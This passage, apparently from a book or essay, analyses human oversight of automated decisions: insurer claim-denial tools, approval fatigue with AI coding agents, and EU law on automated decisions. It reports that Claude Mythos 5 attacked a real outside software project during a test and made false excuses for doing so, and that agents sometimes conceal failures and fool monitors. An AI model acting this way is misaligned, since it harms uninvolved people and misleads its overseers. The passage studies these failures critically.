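Allegheny's staff could catch a wrong score because they read the family's file and heard about the caller's concerns. Doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, denied claims without opening the patients' files, according to a March 2023 investigation by the news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The investigation drew on internal documents and interviews with former employees.

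### From a list of codes to a signature

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), is rule-based software and doesn't learn from data. A team under Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, listed certain tests and procedures, along with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for each one. When a doctor bills Cigna for one of these, the software checks whether the list pairs that procedure with the patient's diagnosis. If it does, Cigna pays. If it doesn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Former employees said that medical directors signed denials of these claims in batches without seeing patient records, and one said it takes "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

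One denial was for a $350 blood test. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. The result confirmed it, but Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside doctor read his records and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. A trade article, RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark*, calls this a poor example but says there is little doubt that Cigna denies some claims it should pay.

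Cigna (2023) replied that the press had misrepresented a simple way of paying doctors faster. It says that PxDx involves no algorithms or AI, that it covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it pays 94% of the claims automatically. The review comes after treatment, so patients still get their care, and their doctors can correct the code or appeal. In its answer to a later lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

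If the 94% figure also held in early 2022, the 300,000 denials came from about 5 million claims. Most of those patients and their doctors benefited from quick payment, and no doctor at Cigna needed to look at their claims. The dispute is about the 6% of claims that were denied.

### Why Cigna needed a doctor

Many states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer denies it for medical reasons. The signature made each denial look like a medical judgement, although Muney told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. A former executive who helped conceive the system said that his team had feared a "legal gray zone", but that Cigna's lawyers approved the system. If these accounts are right, the signature was a ceremony in Meyer and Rowan's sense.

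PxDx also made denials much cheaper. Normally a nurse screens a doubtful claim and a doctor reviews it, which former executives said could cost a few hundred dollars. Cheap tests cost less than that, so Cigna paid for them. The expense of a proper review had therefore protected patients, however good the reviewers were. In 2014 Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Until then, it had paid for every such test without review.

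### What a doctor can correct in 1.2 seconds

Of the four conditions for effective oversight, the doctors may have had causal power, since they could presumably refuse to sign. They lacked knowledge of the patient. Two former Cigna doctors said that the claims didn't include even basic information such as race and gender. Signing 50 denials at once left no time to think about any one, so self-control made little difference. Their intentions are harder to judge. Cigna sent medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which could encourage speed, but the company says they had no incentive to deny claims.

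The earlier formula for what a check removes, e·c − (1 − e)·f, shows how little such a doctor can do. Here e is the share of the software's denials that are wrong. A doctor who signs everything corrects no wrong denials (c = 0) and spoils no correct ones (f = 0). A more sceptical doctor who still doesn't open the files can only guess. If this doctor reverses a share r of the denials at random, c and f both equal r, and

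errors removed = e·r − (1 − e)·r = r(2e − 1)

Reversing denials at random corrects more errors than it adds only if more than half of the denials are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong and the doctors reversed 2% at random. They would correct 600 errors and add 5,400. Paying for an unnecessary test may do less harm than denying a necessary one, but random payments are a poor way to help patients. A doctor might spot an absurd pairing from the codes alone, but then Cigna should correct the list.

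Telling the doctors to be more careful would therefore have achieved almost nothing unless they also opened the files. At 1.2 seconds each, the 300,000 claims took 100 hours to review, while spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours.

### The dispute over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool its subsidiary naviHealth developed. The tool compares a patient leaving hospital with about six million others in a database and estimates how many days of further care the patient will need. UnitedHealth uses it for stays in skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover from an illness or injury. The patients in the lawsuit had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers offer as an alternative to original Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people.

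Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and that his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026) describes another patient, Carol Clemens, who could not eat, talk or walk when UnitedHealth found further rehabilitation medically unnecessary. The plaintiffs claim that no human expert made that decision.

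A prediction can be right on average and still wrong for an individual patient. If it gives the median stay for similar patients, about half of them will need longer. A nurse or physiotherapist who sees a patient every day can often tell whether that patient will. But staff must be free to act on what they see, and the plaintiffs say they weren't. Potter, a critic of American health insurers, cites reporting by the news site STAT that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to a group's average, staff could still have given one patient more days, but only by giving others fewer.

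UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, left that question for later but required the company to hand over documents about how the tool works, how its own AI review board oversaw it, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff involved. The order also cites a 2024 Senate staff report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth's services and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company adopted both at the same time, the increase doesn't show how much the tool contributed. *The AIgorithm That Said No*, from the American Council on Science and Health, mentions a peer-reviewed study in which nH Predict cut coverage of such care by 13%, but some of the lost days may have been unnecessary.

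The 90% error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes from the plaintiffs, who allege that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate is weak evidence of how often nH Predict was wrong about the others.

### What the courts have decided

Neither court has decided whether the insurer did what the plaintiffs allege. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions, since they were the ones using PxDx. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical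 director pushes the button". At that stage he had to assume that the allegations were true. He dismissed the PxDx claims of three of the six plaintiffs because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not handled their bills.

By August 2026, two plaintiffs remained. Both sides proposed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent everyone in their position. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna faces another class action over PxDx in Connecticut.

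In the UnitedHealth case, the judge allowed breach-of-contract claims to proceed because the company's documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to apply to represent other patients and required both sides to be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may change, since the *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in September, extended one deadline and told the parties to propose new dates for others. UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) three days later.

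### New rules for reviewers

Since January 2025, a California law, SB 1120, has required a qualified clinician to make any insurer's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. An earlier California rule already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care on that ground, and the plaintiffs accuse Cigna of breaking it. A regulator can easily check whether a clinician signed a denial, but the signature doesn't show whether the clinician read anything first.

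More states are proposing laws on AI in claims review, and the law firm Reed Smith warns that these may also restrict algorithms that insurers have used for years. That could help patients, because a law that covered only machine learning would not apply to PxDx, and a wrongful denial harms a patient whichever kind of software produced it.

In 2026, Medicare began a trial called WISeR, which brings AI-assisted prior authorization to parts of original Medicare. Prior authorization requires a provider to get approval before treating a patient, and original Medicare had rarely used it. According to Undark (2026), the trial runs in six states until December 2031 and combines machine learning with review by clinicians. It covers services that Medicare considers prone to overuse or fraud, such as skin substitutes and keyhole surgery for knee arthritis. A wrong denial can do more harm under WISeR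 than under PxDx, because it can delay the treatment itself.

InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims* reports that health economists who studied WISeR's opening weeks concluded from existing evidence that prior authorization leads to more denials when AI assists than when humans work alone. More denials could mean less waste or more mistakes, and the increase doesn't show how carefully anyone read the files. To learn whether WISeR or the California law has improved reviews, regulators would need to know how long clinicians spend on each denial, how often they reject the software's recommendation, and how often an independent doctor who reads the same file agrees with them. Review time alone would be easy to fake, since a reviewer can leave a file open on the screen.

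### Which denials need a doctor

A computer can handle a denial alone if the rule is clear and everything that matters is in the claim, as with a duplicate bill, a missing code, or a treatment that the policy excludes for everyone. A doctor who signs such a denial adds nothing. But no list of codes could settle whether Clemens needed another week of rehabilitation, because that depended on her condition, her progress, and what doctors consider a reasonable chance of improvement, which is partly collective knowledge. The clinician who decides such a case needs the file, enough time, and permission to depart from the prediction.

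The vitamin D test falls between these two kinds. Matching the codes takes no judgement, but somebody had to decide which diagnoses belonged on the list. Cigna lists more than 200 for this test and cites research that testing other patients doesn't improve their treatment. It also says Medicare has a similar process for denying claims that lack a suitable diagnosis code. ProPublica says Medicare's system rejects wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject payment on medical grounds. The two therefore disagree about where a coding rule becomes a medical decision. I would apply medical judgement when the list is written, because one mistake there affects thousands of patients.

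A current language model could also read every file, which Cigna's doctors had no time to do. An insurer could let the model approve claims that the records clearly support and send the rest to a doctor. AMIA, an association of medical informatics specialists, says AI must never be the sole basis for denying care. This arrangement would meet that requirement because the model could not deny claims.

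### Tests, audits and appeals

An insurer can check a coding rule before using it by running the rule on last year's claims and having doctors read some of the files it would have denied. Cigna forecast how many nerve tests its new rule would deny and how much money this would save. With such a check, it could also have estimated how many of those 17,800 patients needed the test. The check might also catch a rule that requires proof of a deficiency before the insurer pays for the test that could prove it.

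Once the rule is in use, doctors can audit a random sample of denials. In the 100 hours that Cigna's doctors spent on 300,000 signatures, they could have read 400 files for 15 minutes each. If 10% of the sampled denials were wrong, the margin of error would be about

2 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.03

so the true rate would probably be between 7% and 13%. With 50 procedures, 400 files is only eight per procedure, so the auditors should take more from those with the most denials or successful appeals. When they find a bad rule, the insurer can correct it and pay everyone it affected, including people who never complained. The signatures couldn't have revealed any of this.

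An audit won't help a patient with an unusual case that nobody sampled, so patients also need appeals, but few use them now. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. In 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests, according to Potter, and patients appealed about 12% of these and won more than 80% of the time. Appeals reversed roughly one denial in ten, and nobody outside the insurers checked most of the others. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* partly attributes the low number of appeals to letters that patients struggle to understand. A better letter would name the missing diagnosis or fact and let the patient's doctor supply it on a short form. Insurers should also keep paying for nursing facility care until they decide the appeal, because few families can pay for months of care while they wait.

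For denials that only apply a written rule, these three measures would probably protect patients better than a signature on each case. They would work badly if the insurer ran them alone, since it can save money on every wrong denial that nobody challenges. (Cigna says its savings go to employers and other clients, but those clients also benefit when it pays out less.) AMIA wants independent auditors to examine the models and wants insurers to learn from appeal results, and Ziegler argues that the government must demand more information from insurers. Regulators could also fine an insurer for each wrongful denial that an audit finds. This would restore some of the cost of denying claims, which once made it cheaper for Cigna to pay them.

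## Users who approve the actions of AI agents

Cigna's doctors signed denials in bulk because their employer had organized the work that way. Many people who use AI agents have fallen into a similar habit, although nobody set them a target. Users approve 97% of the actions for which Claude Code asks permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A model can only produce text, so when an agent needs to act, the model writes out the action, such as a command that deletes a folder, and the software around it carries it out. The software can pause first and show the action to the user, who can allow it, refuse it, or turn off the prompt for actions of that kind. Developers can add the same pause before an agent sends an email or pays for something. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code originally asked for the user's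 approval by default before it ran commands or changed files.

An approval request takes a few seconds to read, but a day's work with an agent can bring dozens or hundreds of them. Nearly all are harmless, and each one interrupts whatever the user was doing. After thirty harmless requests, few people read the next one closely. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue.

### Testing whether people read the requests

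A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading. If one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%. Planting a dangerous command and seeing whether people approve it is more informative.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, a research firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. (Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose.) Anthropic then put the same commands through an automated check, a model that judges each action before it runs. From the published totals one can work out how the two overlapped:

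| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89.0%. Using both would have caught 89.6%, so adding human approval would have stopped only six more commands in 1,053. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

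The testers were working in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose, so the owner of a project might have been more careful. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits when people let it run longer. But the testers were professionals looking at clearly dangerous commands, and busy ordinary users probably don't do much better.

### How supervision changes with experience

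Users often turn off permission requests to avoid the interruptions. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed the requests or turned them off for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

As users gain experience, they shift from approving an AI agent's individual actions to monitoring its work and interrupting when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Newcomers interrupted 5% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), and experienced users interrupted about 9%.

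The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. This is mostly relational knowledge, and the human clearly adds something by supplying it. But an interruption doesn't show that the user stopped the right action, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. By January 2026, the longest turns lasted over 45 minutes, and a user who starts one and leaves isn't supervising the agent.

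Users pay more attention to plans than to single actions. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. Part of the difference must arise because rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to refine it. But a user can also tell whether a plan is what she wanted done, whereas to judge a single command, she has to work out what it will do and how it fits with everything the agent has done so far.

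### How agents weaken their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that better attention alone won't solve this, because working with agents gradually weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Their August paper is a position paper and reports no new experiments.

An AI agent produces plans, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. Long tasks are even harder to oversee because the user has to remember the goal, the current step and everything the agent has already changed, often while doing other work. The user also wants the task finished, which can conflict with her responsibility to stop the agent when necessary.

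Most of what she reads is the agent's own account. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was right if it passed its tests. Agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by making up a file they could not find, and she cannot tell this from a fluent summary. People are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view.

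In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the longer-term problem as an irony of automation. An operator who steps in only when a machine fails gets little practice but has to handle the hard failures that remain. Mitchell and colleagues add that approvals could create a feedback loop. If developers train models on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident, skimmable summaries, which will make users even less likely to read carefully.

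That loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened. Much of their other evidence concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and doesn't directly test whether supervising an agent makes someone a worse supervisor. Experienced users interrupt agents more often, which is some evidence against a general decline, at least among programmers. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as they happen.

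### The overseer's own tacit knowledge

An approval request rarely contains the information needed to judge it. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder called "old". The request looks harmless unless the user knows that a colleague keeps the only copy of last year's contracts there. The user knows this because she used to do the filing, but it never occurred to her to tell the agent. If the agent does the filing from now on, she will stop learning such facts, and in a year she will be judging requests using outdated knowledge of the office.

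Other parts of an overseer's know-how depend on practice in spotting problems by eye. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

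A fall of six percentage points would mean many missed growths, but the study's design doesn't rule out other explanations. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with AI, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 compared with 795, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. Detection with the AI switched on was about 25%, also below the earlier rate. In trials, these systems usually raise detection, so something besides lost skill had probably changed.

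Three months also seems a short time for a doctor who has done thousands of examinations to lose the skill. She may instead have got used to waiting for the marks and searched less carefully without them. That would be bad for her patients too, but a habit may be easier to reverse than a lost skill. To tell which happened, researchers could randomly give some doctors AI for a year, then have everyone work without it and see how quickly any gap between the groups closed.

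### Who will learn to judge the work

Those 19 doctors had learned to find adenomas by themselves. A trainee who always has the marks on the screen may never learn to, and Mitchell and colleagues raise the same concern about beginners in general. In offices, juniors have traditionally done the dull work, such as first drafts, simple bug fixes and reconciling accounts, and their seniors have corrected it. Although the work itself often had little value, juniors learned from it what usually goes wrong, and learned from the corrections what their group considers acceptable. If agents produce the first drafts, somebody still has to judge them, and today's juniors will have that job in ten years.

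The customer-support study gives some reason for hope, because new support staff who had followed the AI assistant's suggestions still worked faster when it broke down. But they dealt with customers themselves and saw how each one responded. A junior who approves an AI agent's finished work gets much less feedback, and learns that she approved something bad only if someone else notices and tells her.

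Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their underlying task without AI. A junior could do one case in five unaided, then compare the result with the agent's and with a senior colleague's corrections. This would take up the firm's time now, while the benefit would come years later and might go to another employer. Every firm would rather hire experienced reviewers trained elsewhere, so I expect most firms to do too little of this unless a profession or regulator requires it.

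### Knowing a rule and breaking it

So far, the case for oversight has rested on know-how that the model lacks. An incident in July 2026 shows why a firm should keep checking even after the model has learned the work and the local rules.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 and other models. Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to attack only a simulated network, but it attacked a real open-source software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. Out-Law reported that the maintainer noticed the malicious code and refused it. No harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

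Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the safeguards against hacking were off, which made the test conditions unusual. Even so, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a simulation. They added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise to the notes the model reads when it resumes a long task. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it about the maintainer. When asked, it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds once the notes contained about four such facts. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run they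 observed, even after 16 facts. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models tested, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

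Collins might reply that these models don't have the norm at all, because on his account knowing what is appropriate means acting appropriately as the occasion demands, which takes much more than reciting the rule on request. But people break rules they fully understand, and nobody concludes that an embezzler lacks social knowledge. An employer doesn't have to settle this question. Even if an agent answers every question about the company handbook correctly, the employer still has to test what it does during a long and frustrating task.

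Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by stating that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons didn't support this. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools. All such errors that Järviniemi and colleagues identified favored continuing the task. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect it comes from training that rewards finishing tasks, though they had little information about the training.

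Newer Claude models behaved much better. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were far more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary work. When Mythos 5 and two other models held back, they did so mostly because of practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome.

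### Asking only about actions that matter

The maintainer was dealing with an odd change to a project he was responsible for. Few approval requests are like that, and a sensible design would keep only those. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of nearly a million actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only about irreversible actions would make eight requests per 1,000 actions. Anthropic argues on similar grounds that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action. However, the estimate came from Claude, which judged each action from limited context. A reversible mistake can also do damage if nobody notices it.

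Since August, Claude Code has used the automated check by default for most individual and team subscribers. The software allows the agent to read files and make edits within the project, and a model checks most other actions. If the model blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

The check uses only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the check to a bad decision. This seems wise given Mythos 5's excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues say that in a similar incident at Anthropic, a monitor that reviewed the model's work afterwards would probably have missed the problem because the model's reasoning made its actions seem acceptable.

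In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the check wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. How much a vague request permits is partly collective knowledge, because it depends on who is asking and how the team works, but the user can answer that kind of question in a second.

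Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The automated check may not have caused the whole difference, because users chose their own mode and a model did the grading.

Asking users for approval less often won't be enough by itself, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before fatigue had set in. A request should also show people what they could lose. "Delete 214 files, 12 of which have no other copy" is easier to judge than the command itself. Claude Code's check never approves the most dangerous actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants such an action has to leave that mode or run the command personally.

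Users can also decide whether to review an action based on whom it affects. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets agents run unattended on all his own code but goes back to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams. He knows what he wants from his own code, but changes to another team's code could upset people whose habits the agent hasn't encountered.

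### Judging first and auditing later

When a decision requires judgement, a reviewer can record her own view before she sees the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because it stops the agent's answer from influencing hers. Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people used an AI's advice to make meals healthier. People relied less on wrong suggestions with designs that made them think first, including one in which they decided before seeing the advice, than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. They liked these designs less, and the designs take time, so a firm might keep them for decisions that set a precedent, such as a new kind of refund.

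Sample audits, like those suggested above for insurance denials, suit the much larger number of actions that a firm can undo. A reviewer can read the logs of twenty finished sessions a month when she is fresh and has time to ask a colleague. Payments and messages need approval beforehand because an audit would come too late to stop them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend audits but give no figures for how much they help.

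A firm can also plant known errors and count how many its reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with the testers. If a team catches 3 out of 20, the manager learns that its approvals provide very little assurance before a real error gets through. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to rate employees. A reviewer who fears a bad score could start refusing anything that looks odd, which would catch more planted errors but also block more of the agent's good work. The firm should therefore count refusals of good work too. A low score is usually a better reason to change how the requests work than to blame the reviewer.

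## European law that requires human oversight

Two European Union laws require human involvement in some automated decisions. Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions that a computer makes alone. The AI Act of 2024 goes further and requires that people be able to oversee AI systems effectively in sensitive uses such as hiring, but this requirement won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

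### Decisions that a computer makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the result.

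The word "solely" suggests that an organization could avoid the rule by having an employee press a button at the end. European data-protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under these guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on the probability that they will repay a loan. A bank refused a loan to the applicant, known as OQ, after receiving a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but SCHUFA withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

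The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in legal protection, according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. SCHUFA knew how the score worked, but the bank, which made the refusal, did not. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

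The court dealt sensibly with human checks that are only a formality, because it looked at how the bank used the scores rather than at who signed the refusal. It left open how strongly a bank must rely on a score. Frequent agreement between the bank's decisions and the scores is ambiguous evidence, since a careful loan officer would also follow a very accurate score nearly every time.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would amend the GDPR, including Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital-rights group, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026), a draft from the Council, which represents national governments, restored the "right not to be subject" wording in May. The draft would also have the European Data Protection Board, which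 coordinates national regulators, write guidelines on some automated decisions. Barczentewicz, who wanted a more permissive reform, complains that this gives the regulators too much power.

The Council agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the institutions agree on a text, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still apply.

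### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act divides the work between two kinds of company. The provider, which develops a high-risk system, must design it so that people can effectively oversee it in use. The deployer, which uses it, must assign the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14, as adopted in 2024, lists what these people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

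- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Most of the law's list fits the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. Understanding the system and interpreting its output fall under the condition that the overseer knows enough, and being able to override or stop the system falls under causal power. But the law's list doesn't mention the overseer's intentions, and a reviewer with all five abilities may still want only to finish quickly.

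The item on automation bias is also rather weak, because a reviewer can know that people trust machines too much and still not know which outputs to doubt. Awareness won't prevent approval fatigue either, so a provider could do more by designing the system to ask for approval less often.

The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

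These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would follow to comply. It also softens a separate duty on staff training, so that companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

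Companies therefore have time to find out what works, but little detailed official guidance to follow. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) helps fill this gap with a template for documenting who oversees a system, what tools they use and how much time they have. It proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is harder to document.

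### A gate or a switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that the two laws place the human in different positions, although their requirements seem similar. They compare a human in the loop to a gate that every decision has to pass, and a human on the loop to a switch that can change or stop a process that runs by itself.

Baum and Laux illustrate the difference with an older ten-level scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level 6, it carries out the suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. This is only one step up the scale, but it changes the human's role completely. If the human falls asleep, the computer carries out none of its suggestions at level 5 and all of them at level 6.

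As worded, Article 22 requires only that a person be a necessary step in the decision, since the decision then isn't "solely" automated. An employee who must click "approve" on every case, but does so without thinking, meets this requirement without overseeing the decisions. California's rule that a clinician must make each medical denial has the same weakness if the clinician doesn't read the file.

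Conversely, a person can oversee a system well without approving individual cases. Suppose a city uses software to award parking permits. A manager decides which applications the software may handle, reads a sample of its decisions every Friday and can switch it off. Baum and Laux call the weekly reading asynchronous oversight and the limits set beforehand anticipatory oversight. Their example of anticipatory oversight is a car's automatic emergency brake. It acts too fast for a driver to intervene, but a person can adjust its sensitivity and revise the setting later.

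When the software wrongly refuses a resident's parking permit, the manager can only reverse the refusal later. That is acceptable for a permit, but in a deportation case a person needs to review the decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux recognize this difference and recommend several layers of oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe such layers in a hospital, where a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a system designer watches for a gradual decline in accuracy, and a compliance officer can order retraining.

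Baum and Laux go a little too far when they say that oversight, by definition, comes from outside the chain of decision. They accept that one person can both oversee and take part in a decision, but consider this a source of conflict. Allegheny County's hotline staff took part in every decision and still overruled the risk score more often when it was wrong. The AI Act's own rule on remote identification also makes two people part of the decision, since they must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Being outside the chain seems to matter less than having independent information and the time to use it.

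Human oversight can also fail when the overseer's judgment is not independent of the system. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, she has learned to see danger in the patterns that the system predicts, and still does even when she overrules it. Her know-how is real and probably tacit, but part of it came from the system she is checking, so she may miss the kinds of danger that the system misses.

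### Does adding a person improve the decision?

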